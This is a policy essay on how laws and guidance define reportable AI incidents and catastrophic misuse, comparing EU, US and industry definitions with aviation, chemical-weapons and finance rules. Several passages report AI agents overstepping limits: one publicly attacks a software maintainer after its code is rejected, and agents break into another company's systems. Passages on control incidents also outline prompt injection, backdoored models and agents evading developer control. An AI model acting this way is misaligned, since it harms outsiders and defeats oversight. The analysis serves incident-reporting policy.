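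The Commission's draft guidance of 26 September 2025 covers Article 73, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. In one of the draft's examples of indirect harm, software misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on it and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The harm still counts even though the doctor made the diagnosis. This is sensible because most AI systems affect people through someone else's decision, and a definition limited to direct harm would exclude nearly everything except robots and vehicles.

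The word "indirectly" doesn't limit how far the chain of causes can extend. Suppose the hospital loses a lawsuit over the scan and closes a ward to pay for it, and a patient who would have gone there dies. The software contributed to the death in some sense, but hardly anyone would want it reported as an AI incident. Guidance therefore has to set a limit, probably based on what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

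The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced the draft, lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. But every item in Article 3(49) describes something that has already gone wrong. If a provider finds the fault in its scan software before any doctor relies on it, the provider does not have to report the fault under that definition, even though other hospitals may be running the same version.

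Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The guidance still appears to be a draft. The definition already matters because developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55.

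### Control incidents and the word "uninstructed"

The American definition mainly tests the agent's conduct. An action can count even if it harms nobody and affects no one outside the company. The limits that the agent breaches may be "explicit or implicit", so an action can count even if nobody had thought to forbid it. By comparison, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Someone applying that definition has to judge the consequences as well as the failure.

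An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent obeys, it is following an adversary's instructions, so NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built to misbehave when it receives a certain signal.

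The definition also excludes deliberate misuse, though not by name, because someone instructed the agent's action. A criminal who sets up an agent to rob a bank is its operator, and one who tricks a bank's own agent into sending him money is an adversarial source.

The agencies contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. This explains the exclusion fairly well. When an injected command makes an agent forward confidential files, the company needs to find the attacker and screen what its agent reads. If the agent forwards them because this seemed a quick way to finish its task, there is no attacker, and the company has to change the agent or its surroundings. One event can still be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to.

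However, the two cases of forwarded files look identical to the recipient. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of everything the agent had read. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop doubted whether conventional monitoring would capture prompt injections. They added that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently the second time. A company could therefore have good evidence that its agent broke a rule but no evidence about whether anyone had told it to do so.

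The wording also leaves some cases unclear. If a colleague carelessly e-mails an agent an instruction to delete a folder it should have kept, the deletion is uninstructed on a literal reading, because the colleague is neither the operator nor an adversary. In another case, an attacker might ask an agent for one file, and the agent might then steal a password and copy the whole archive. The attacker instructed the start of this but perhaps not the rest, and the phrase "primary cause" doesn't specify how much the agent must have done on its own.

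TechRadar calls the exclusion of injected and backdoored agents a blind spot. The exclusion is defensible in guidance on keeping agents under control, but it would be a serious gap in a statute that used the definition as its only trigger for reporting, because developers would have no duty to report even the worst misuse. Others are likely to borrow the definition, since the National Law Review expects it to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A companion definition may follow, because NIST is considering a separate part of its main incident guide for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

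A "control near-miss" is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which is a breach of controls whether or not it causes harm. An agent that gets through a firewall has caused a control incident even if it does no damage. If the firewall stops it, the event is at most a near-miss. The definition therefore covers events earlier in the chain leading to harm than most near-miss definitions do, and it could produce a great many records at a company whose agents run into blocked connections all day. The guidance asks companies to share these records but does not require it.

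### What a developer can observe

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in Article 3(49). Gomez and colleagues argue that to use one such term, "infringement of obligations under Union law", as a trigger, a developer would first have to find every relevant obligation, work out what infringes each one, and identify signs of infringement that its own data could show. They also argue that developers lack the measure of seriousness needed to apply "serious harm to a person's health".

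They base this conclusion on the text of the laws and did not examine any developer's records. In their wider study, they applied their own eight-step procedure to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. The results show how much judgement such terms require. The paper reports that two clusters of harm, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, qualified at the severity step, which requires level 4 on a five-point scale, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category against the scale's numerical descriptions. The procedure's own designers got both answers from it, so a compliance officer with a deadline will probably be no more consistent.

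Existing rules answer part of the objection. EU law on medical devices already treats life-threatening illness, permanent impairment and a stay in hospital as serious, and AI guidance can use the same criteria. Regulators can also set numerical thresholds. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance, which Gomez and colleagues recommend as a model, use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes a guide published by Spain's AI agency on turning a system's data into indicators with automatic alerts.

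However clearly serious injury is defined, a developer cannot report an injury it never hears about. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents they identify, but a member of the public who uses a chatbot at home has no such duty. The objection is therefore strong against effect tests but much weaker against conduct tests, for which the developer usually holds the evidence. Even for conduct tests, the records may be poor, and NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release.

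### The developer as judge of its own case

General terms let developers decide what counts as reportable, and Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have the least incentive of anyone to report. The American guidance adds to this discretion by letting each company set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents.

One reply is to require a report on reasonable suspicion, and simple arithmetic supports it. Let p be the probability that an event is one the authority would want to know about, and let M and F again stand for the costs of a miss and of a needless report. Staying silent costs pM on average, and reporting costs (1 − p)F. Reporting is better when

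p > F / (M + F).

If a miss is 18 times as bad as a needless report, the developer should report at any probability above 1/19, or about 5%. A rule that let it wait until it was 90% sure would make sense only if a needless report were nine times as bad as a miss.

A developer that weighs only its own costs may reach a different answer. Suppose a needless report costs the developer $4,000, but it expects a miss to cost it only $1,000 because few misses come to light. It is then in the developer's interest to report only when it is more than 80% sure that a report is needed. A legal standard of reasonable suspicion overrides that calculation, at least on paper, and lets an authority check afterwards what the staff knew and what a careful company would have suspected.

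Article 73 already does part of this. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure and ten for a death, both of which can run from a reasonable suspicion. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, requires more certainty but allows less time. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that gives a manufacturer 24 hours to send a first warning, starting when an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty".

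Standards based on suspicion also have a weakness, because a company that doesn't look for incidents will suspect nothing. The duty to report therefore has to cover what the developer should have known, and probably needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. It also helps to make reporting less risky for developers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis also observes that the code, unlike the AI Act, requires developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks. This gives developers a reason to record events they don't have to report.

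### Several systems and many small harms

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the Commission's draft assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a single chain of cause and effect. It cites German petrol stations whose pricing programs reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone arranging it. The usual legal test, whether the harm would have happened without the system, can fail completely in such cases. Suppose three stations use pricing software, and the price stays high as long as any two of the programs match each other. Removing any one program would leave the price unchanged, so each developer can truthfully say that its own system made no difference, even though the three systems together caused the high price.

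Better wording solves the legal part of this problem. A clause can cover harm to which a system "contributed", and the OECD's phrases "one or more AI systems" and "series of events" already avoid the assumption that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise. Evidence is still a problem because each developer sees only its own program. Perhaps only an authority that receives reports from all three could recognise the pattern.

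Harm can also build up within one product. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For most individual conversations, nobody can establish that the chatbot caused the person's condition, and the incident has no clear start date. Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harms as banks treat fraud losses, by setting a normal level and requiring a report when the figure rises too far above it. If the threshold were 0.09%, a service with 700 million weekly users would have to report once more than 630,000 people were affected, up from about 490,000 at 0.07%. But OpenAI and Anthropic categorize related harms differently, and until they agree on categories, each company would in effect choose its own normal level.

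## The case for combining a general test with a list

General criteria give developers room to decide what counts, and closed lists leave out whatever is new. A law can reduce both problems by making a general test decisive, listing known cases to guide its use, and authorizing someone to update the list. The International Health Regulations work roughly this way. As Gomez and colleagues note, a government must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. It applies the four general questions only to other outbreaks.

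Gomez and colleagues' procedure for AI has a similar structure. An incident goes straight to other authorities, whatever the harm so far, if an AI system has helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction, if a model's weights have leaked, or if the developer has lost control of the system. Other incidents first have to pass tests of severity and spread.

### Five drafting devices

An illustrative list gives examples of events that meet a general test, usually after "including" or "such as". Unlisted events that meet the test also count. The list helps most when an event closely resembles an example, and someone who finds no match still has to apply the test.

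The list has more force if a listed event is presumed reportable unless the company shows that the event fails the general test. If the list includes theft of model weights, a developer that wants to avoid reporting a theft would have to prove, for example, that the stolen file was too corrupted to run. The smallpox rule is stricter, since a government cannot avoid reporting a case by arguing that it was harmless.

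A residual clause is a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "or any other event of similar gravity". It resembles an illustrative list, but its meaning depends more on the listed items, because an unlisted event must be similar to them to count.

Under delegated amendment, the legislature lets an agency or committee change the list. In American drug law, for example, the Attorney General can add a drug to the list of controlled substances on 30 days' notice if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The addition lasts two years, or three with an extension, while the government completes the ordinary procedure. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld this power, even though people can go to prison for offenses involving a listed drug. An agency with the same power over a list of AI events could add a new kind of event in a month or two, while an ordinary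 California bill would take about 18 months.

The last device is a review date, by which someone must reconsider the list, but people miss deadlines. EU legislators required a review of their 2010 regulation on air accident investigations by 3 December 2014. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2016) is dated 27 April 2016, almost 17 months later, although the Commission had begun consulting in 2014. A law can instead make listed items lapse unless someone renews them, but then a useful item may lapse through neglect.

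### How a list can narrow the test

Courts often read general words in light of the specific words beside them, a principle called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) illustrates it with a law against leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. A hamster may well count as another pet, but an alligator does not, because dogs and cats suggest animals that fit into an ordinary household. This reading excludes alligators even though the law exists to prevent cruelty and they can suffer in a hot car too.

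The principle is based on the idea that legislators choose their words for a reason. Parchomovsky and Stein cite a 1979 California case in which the court reasoned that legislators who wanted the general words to cover everything would not have mentioned particular things. They also discuss *Bullock v. BankChampaign* (2013), which concerned a bankruptcy law that keeps people from escaping debts arising from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" as a trustee. Defalcation can mean any failure to meet an obligation, but the Supreme Court limited it to conduct about as blameworthy as the other three, so the term did not cover a trustee's honest mistake.

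Before it struck down the violent-felony clause in *Johnson*, the Court had already used the clause's examples to narrow its general words in this way. In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Court accepted that drunk driving seriously risks injury to others, which was all that the general words required. It still held that drunk driving was not a violent felony, because it lacked the purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct typical of the clause's examples, which were burglary, arson, extortion and crimes with explosives.

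Parchomovsky and Stein consider this narrowing an advantage because people can be sure about the listed items and make a good guess about the rest, and courts cannot stretch the law to cover whatever they dislike. They argue that a list with a general category is often better than a pure rule or a pure standard. Their argument is persuasive for a prohibition, where people need to know what they may do, but less so for a duty to report new dangers, because the events an authority most needs to hear about may be least like the examples.

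Drafters can reduce the effect by putting the general test before the list, since courts tend to apply the principle less readily in that order, and by stating that the examples do not limit the test. They can also choose examples that share only the feature that matters, because a reader who sees only break-ins listed will reasonably conclude that the law is about break-ins.

### Near-accidents in aviation

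The Terrorist Financing Convention also joins a list to a general clause, but aviation has the longest relevant record for incidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, defines a serious incident as one in which there was "a high probability of an accident". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains the annex, supplies examples. Hong Kong's accident investigator, the AAIA, publishes a version with 20, including near collisions, fires on board, incapacitated pilots and fuel emergencies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) attaches a similar list, which "is not exhaustive and only serves as guidance".

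The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) says that some states still treated the examples as a closed list, using them "as a checklist", which nobody had intended. It adds that states seem to investigate too few serious incidents, because few of the reports ICAO holds concern them. The list may not be the cause, since the definition also leaves each state to judge what counts as a "high probability".

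The 2020 edition of the annex added a method for making that judgement. Investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how many defences remained, ignoring any that failed. The event is a serious incident only if an accident was credible and few or no defences were left. If the only engine of a small aircraft fails over a city, the incident is serious, because little remains to prevent injury. The same failure above an airfield is an ordinary incident. So is the failure of one engine on a twin-engined jet at cruising height, since the likely result is a diversion to another airport.

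Yet *Definition of a serious incident*, a page from the Swiss investigators SUST, lists "engine failures" among its typical examples without any such qualification. Someone who read only the examples would report the jet, even though it would not be classified as serious under the 2020 method. The list can therefore be too broad as well as too narrow. The AAIA addresses this by stating that a listed event may not qualify if effective defences remained.

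The Australian Transport Safety Bureau solves this better by using the list and the test at different stages. Its amended rules require reports of all listed events, and its investigators then decide which were serious. It also advises authorities to require reports of any unlisted event that made an accident highly probable. For most events, then, an airline only has to recognise a description, and investigators who see reports from the whole industry make the more difficult judgement.

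A near-disaster at San Francisco airport in 2017 shows why that division is useful. On the night of 7 July, the pilots of an Air Canada flight mistook a taxiway where four airliners were waiting for their runway. According to the NTSB, the American accident investigator, the aircraft came down to about 60 feet and passed an estimated 13.5 feet above another aircraft's tail before it climbed away. Nobody was hurt, so a test of actual harm would have missed the event. The BEA, the French accident investigator, lists it as a serious incident in *Serious Incident to the Airbus A320 registered C-FKCK*.

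The controller on duty filed a report about an hour and a half later, because a fixed rule required one whenever a pilot abandoned a landing within half a mile of the runway's landing threshold. He did not have to judge how close the aircraft had come to disaster. Senior Air Canada officials realised how serious the event was too late to save the cockpit recording. The aircraft had already flown again and its recorder had overwritten the conversation, so investigators never heard it.

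The 2020 revision also shows how states can delegate amendments to a smaller body. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states, can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote unless a majority of all member states object. ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments* records that the Council adopted the new edition on 19 March 2020 and that it applied from November, about eight months later. That is slow compared with the American drug procedure, but renegotiating the treaty would have taken years.

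### Chemical weapons and the Salisbury poisoning

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a general test to define what it bans and a list to organise inspections. Under the test, called the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Three schedules name chemicals that states must declare and open to verification, under rules that vary with how dangerous the chemicals are. A poison that is not on the schedules is still a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill.

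On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after contact with the same poison. The schedules did not list the agent, but the general purpose criterion covered the attack. In September 2018, British prosecutors announced charges against two Russian suspects. These included use of a chemical weapon under an Act built on the same criterion, so no list had to be amended first.

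Because the schedules omitted the Salisbury agent, the declarations, production limits and routine inspections that apply to the most dangerous scheduled chemicals did not apply to it by name. In November 2019, the Convention's members added Novichok agents and some related chemicals, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The change came into force on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. If the treaty had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, it would not have banned the Salisbury agent until then.

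A drawback of the criterion is that someone has to establish purpose. The words on type and quantity make this easier, since keeping far more of a poison than any laboratory could use suggests an illegitimate purpose. A definition of AI misuse could treat conduct as evidence in a similar way. One question to a chatbot about a toxin may come from a student, but an innocent explanation is much less likely if the user spends weeks trying to get around its refusals. As in the Convention, the definition could stay general while a list, in this case of dangerous capabilities, determined which models need monitoring.

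A public list of dangers also informs anyone who wants to cause them. This is a good reason to keep the listed items broad, and perhaps to put some technical detail in confidential guidance, although that gives less fair notice of what must be reported.

### Graduated thresholds in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm usually has to report a computer incident as "major" only if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds. The thresholds that Gomez and colleagues cite include more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients affected, effects in two or more member states, a cost above €100,000, and two hours of downtime for critical services.

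Suppose a bank's payment service fails for three hours and affects 40,000 of its 300,000 clients. The outage exceeds the two-hour downtime threshold and, at 13% of clients, the threshold for clients affected, so the bank must report it. If the bank had two million clients, 40,000 would be only 2%. The outage would then cross only the downtime threshold, and the bank would not have to report it unless it crossed another. Requiring two thresholds filters out events that are large in one respect but trivial in the rest.

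Even a well-designed list can carry over assumptions from the cases its drafters knew. DORA also counts any successful, malicious intrusion into a critical service that may lead to a loss of data, without requiring a second threshold. This resembles the smallpox rule, but its wording implies a human attacker. If an AI agent broke into a bank to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, lawyers could dispute whether the intrusion was malicious.

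DORA's rules also count a series of small failures as one incident if they appear to have the same root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. SB 53 has no such provision, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so an AI developer in California could treat 20 small break-ins caused by one fault as 20 separate events, each below the threshold.

The thresholds are in a separate regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 under powers granted by DORA, so the Commission can change one from 10% to 5%, for example, without legislators amending DORA. DORA is too recent for anyone to know how well its thresholds identify the incidents that matter. They suit finance partly because banks already count clients and minutes of downtime, whereas AI developers have no equally settled measure of how far an agent exceeded its instructions.

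### One clause in three versions

The following invented clause is a general test:

> A developer shall report any event in which its AI system takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that causes, or could foreseeably have caused, serious harm to people outside the company.

One of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues studied is a borderline case for it. After the maintainer of a software project rejected an AI agent's code, the agent researched the maintainer and publicly attacked them. The paper lists the agent's operator and underlying model as unidentified. But suppose a developer traces the agent to its own model and finds that nobody told the agent to do this.

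| Version | Words added after "outside the company" | Must the developer report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| General test alone | None | Arguable, since damage to a reputation can be serious |
| With a closed list | "... but only harm from (a) entry into a computer system without permission, (b) theft or destruction of data, or (c) the disabling of a security measure" | No |
| With an illustrative list | "... such as harm from (a) entry into a computer system without permission, (b) theft or destruction of data, or (c) the disabling of a security measure" | Probably not, because every example concerns computer security |

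The closed list at least gives a definite answer. The illustrative list, meant to help people apply the general test, makes a report less likely here than the test alone would. A cautious compliance officer who might have reported the attack under the test alone could reasonably conclude from the examples that the law is about hacking.

Adding "(d) threats against a person or public attacks on one" would cover the maintainer's case directly. It would also change how people read the other items, because the items' common feature would be harm to outsiders by any means. That would make it easier to include an agent that deceives a hospital clerk into sending patient files, although no item describes such a case. The choice of examples may matter more than the phrase that introduces them.

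A clause with all the devices except a residual clause, which the general test makes unnecessary, might continue like this:

> (2) An event described in the Schedule is reportable unless the developer shows that it does not meet the test in subsection (1).
>
> (3) The Schedule does not limit subsection (1).
>
> (4) On 30 days' notice, the agency may add to the Schedule any kind of event likely to meet subsection (1). An addition lapses after two years unless the agency renews it after public consultation.
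>
> (5) The agency shall review the Schedule every year and publish its reasons for changing it or leaving it unchanged.

Under this version, the agency could add public attacks by agents to the Schedule within weeks of learning about the first one. Subsection (4) stops the agency from using the Schedule to demand reports unrelated to the law's purpose. Whether the first attack is reported still depends on subsection (1) and on the developer reading it broadly.

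### Whether a combination has the faults of both

Critics can argue that a combined clause is as vague as a general test and as easy to evade as a list. Aviation offers some support for this, since states used the examples as a checklist although the text presented them as guidance. *Johnson* offers stronger support, since Justice Scalia's opinion compared the violent-felony clause to a list of "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue", followed by other colours that involve shades of red. "Shades of red" is clear enough alone, but adding navy blue makes its meaning uncertain. Examples can therefore make a test harder to understand if they differ too much, or narrow it if they are too alike.

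Wei and Heim's evidence from other industries points to each fault separately. When American rules did not make clear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified. By contrast, some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

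Combining a general test with a list would have helped in each case. A list of documents would have made the carmakers' denials harder to sustain, and a general test of whether the thief could read the data would have prevented the abuse of the exemption. This doesn't prove that a combination works, but the faults of lists and general tests may partly cancel out instead of adding up.

Whether they do depends on how a list changes the reporting of everything else. Take again a year with 20 events that matter, and suppose that developers who have only a general test report half of them, or 10. A list then covers 8 of the 20, and developers report all 8. If they report a share *q* of the other 12, the authority receives 8 + 12*q* reports of events that matter. The combination is better when

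8 + 12*q* > 10,

which means when *q* is above one in six. Even if the list made developers much lazier about unlisted events, so that they reported a quarter of them instead of half, the authority would hear of 11 events instead of 10.

The critics have a stronger argument here, because that sum gives every event equal weight. The drop from a half to a quarter affects only the unlisted events, which include every new kind. If one of them is the first sign of something catastrophic, a few extra reports of familiar break-ins would not make up for missing it. The law can limit this risk by requiring developers to keep a short record of each unlisted event they considered and decided not to report. An authority that inspected those records could tell whether developers were treating the list as a checklist, and would find some of the new events that should be added to the list.

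## Where catastrophic misuse begins: casualty counts, dollar figures and named weapons

A list of catastrophic misuses would include almost no AI cases, unlike a list of incidents. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts, none of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Drafters can use an attack that didn't involve AI as a benchmark, set a threshold for casualties or dollar damage, or name the means, such as a biological weapon. Most laws and bills so far combine a numerical threshold with a list of means.

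### The definitions side by side

The table separates misuse routes from loss-of-control routes, in which the system acts without a person's direction. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Text | People | Money | Misuse routes | Loss-of-control routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, except for weapons | A CBRN weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight |
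| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | A cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A CBRN weapon | Crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
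| Anthropic's draft federal bill (reported October 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A biological weapon; a cyberattack | Evading the developer's controls |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023 version) | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Deliberate misuse, such as building bioweapons | Autonomous action against the designers' intent |

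The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early draft of SB 1047 whose test was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The version that legislators passed in August 2024 instead listed "critical harms", according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The list ended with a clause covering other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition also governed incident reports, since developers would have had 72 hours to report specific events that increased the risk of a critical harm, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

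New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. CalMatters noted that legislators already expected to rewrite most of it in California's language. The amended act appears to use California's threshold of more than 50 people. Before the amendment, harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes that standard as narrower than California's.

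Anthropic's bill grew out of its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The framework prioritizes four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The bill's reported test for blocking a model keeps the first three but omits automated research, which is dangerous mainly because of what it could lead to.

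The two company policies set far higher thresholds than the laws. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are 40 times SB 53's for people and 200 times for money. The gap exists partly because OpenAI uses its definition to decide which abilities to track and when to hold a model back, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. But a company cannot substitute its own threshold in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it (enacted text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

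Each pair of figures implies an exchange rate between people and money. If 50 casualties are as serious as $1 billion in damage, one casualty is worth $20 million. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at about $13 million in 2023. OpenAI's figures imply about $100 million per casualty, so an attack that causes only financial damage has to be very large before it counts. These rates are probably unintended results of choosing round numbers, but they affect which attacks qualify.

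### From 100 casualties to 50

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes an earlier threshold in the bill of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. It calls this a "high threshold" that captures only "the most dire situations". The figure had fallen to 50 by the amendments of 5 September and stayed there when the bill became law later that month.

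The reason for the change is unclear. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on 11 September, lists how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. For example, they had dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The list does not mention the lower casualty figure, which would not belong among concessions to opponents because it widens the definition. One guess is that it was a concession to the bill's supporters.

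Other changes to the same definition made it narrower.

| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that count together | "A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | With "limited human intervention" | With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

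Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down several hospitals, and 80 patients die. The July definition would have excluded the attack because 80 is below its threshold of 100. The September definition probably excludes it because a person directed the attack. If 200 patients had died, the July definition would have covered the attack, but the September definition probably still would not. For attacks like this, the new wording on human oversight mattered far more than the new casualty threshold.

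LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a research institute on AI law, reads the enacted definition as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, however large. That would leave weapons as the only form of misuse the law covers. Another reading is possible, since a person could order an agent to attack a power grid and then leave it unsupervised. A court might accept that such an attack had "no meaningful human oversight", though a developer could not be sure of either ruling.

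### Four past attacks as tests

None of the four attacks below involved AI, so applying the test requires assuming that a model gave the attackers expert help that contributed materially to the harm.

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. In *Ataxia* (2000), a study of chemical and biological terrorism, Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy count 12 deaths and 54 critical or severe injuries among some 5,500 people who sought treatment. The death toll later rose to 14.

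In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The US Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records 22 infections, five of them fatal. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia (2012) put the cost of decontamination at about $320 million, and the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion.

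NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the cost to New York City at $33 billion to $36 billion up to June 2002.

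| Attack | Dead | Seriously injured | More than 50 people? | More than $1 billion? | Company thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 12 at first | 54 | Yes, but only with injuries | No settled figure | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | At most 17 | No | Only on the FBI's estimate | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None known | None known | No | Yes | No |
| 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | Many, with no settled count | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes | Yes on deaths, no on New York's costs |

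With 66 people dead or seriously injured, the Tokyo attack meets SB 53's threshold as enacted, but it would not have met the threshold in the bill's July version or in the RAISE Act as New York first passed it. These results depend on what counts as a serious injury, which SB 53 does not define. If a hospital stay is enough, as in the EU's rules for medical devices, the attack meets all three thresholds, because St Luke's hospital in Tokyo alone admitted more than 100 patients, but if only patients in critical condition count, it probably meets none of them.

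The anthrax letters raise a similar problem about which costs count. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", which plausibly includes the cost of cleaning contaminated buildings. It is doubtful that this also covers investigators' pay or antibiotics for people who might have breathed in spores. If only decontamination counts, the attack falls short of even SB 1047's $500 million threshold. A lawyer might also dispute the part of NotPetya's cost that came from lost business, but the total is high enough that NotPetya would still qualify with much of it excluded.

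Meeting the number is not sufficient, because the attack must also come by a listed route.

| If a model had helped the attackers | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway | Covered | Not covered, because sarin is a chemical weapon |
| Anthrax letters | Covered only if the damage exceeds $1 billion | The same |
| NotPetya | Probably not covered, because people directed it | Covered |
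| 11 September 2001 | Not covered | Not covered |

The deadliest of the four attacks caused almost 60 times as many casualties as SB 53's threshold, but neither text covers it, because the hijackers used airliners. Only SB 1047's residual clause would probably have covered help with such a plot.

### Forecasting a number of deaths

Numerical thresholds have an advantage once an attack is over, because two officials with the same facts will usually agree whether more than 50 people died. But those facts can take months or years to establish. The White House estimate for NotPetya became public months after the attack, and the last death from the Tokyo attack was in 2020.

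A definition meant to prevent misuse has to work before there are any casualties to count. SB 53 therefore refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to harm above the threshold of 50 casualties. Suppose tests suggest that an amateur who made a toxin with a model's help would have a 95% chance of causing five casualties and a 5% chance of causing 1,000. The average is about 55, which is above the threshold, but the most likely result is far below it. If the chance that somebody tries is one in 1,000 a year, the chance of passing 50 casualties is one in 20,000 a year. The law doesn't say how likely a "material" risk must be, so developers still have to judge whether that chance is high enough to count.

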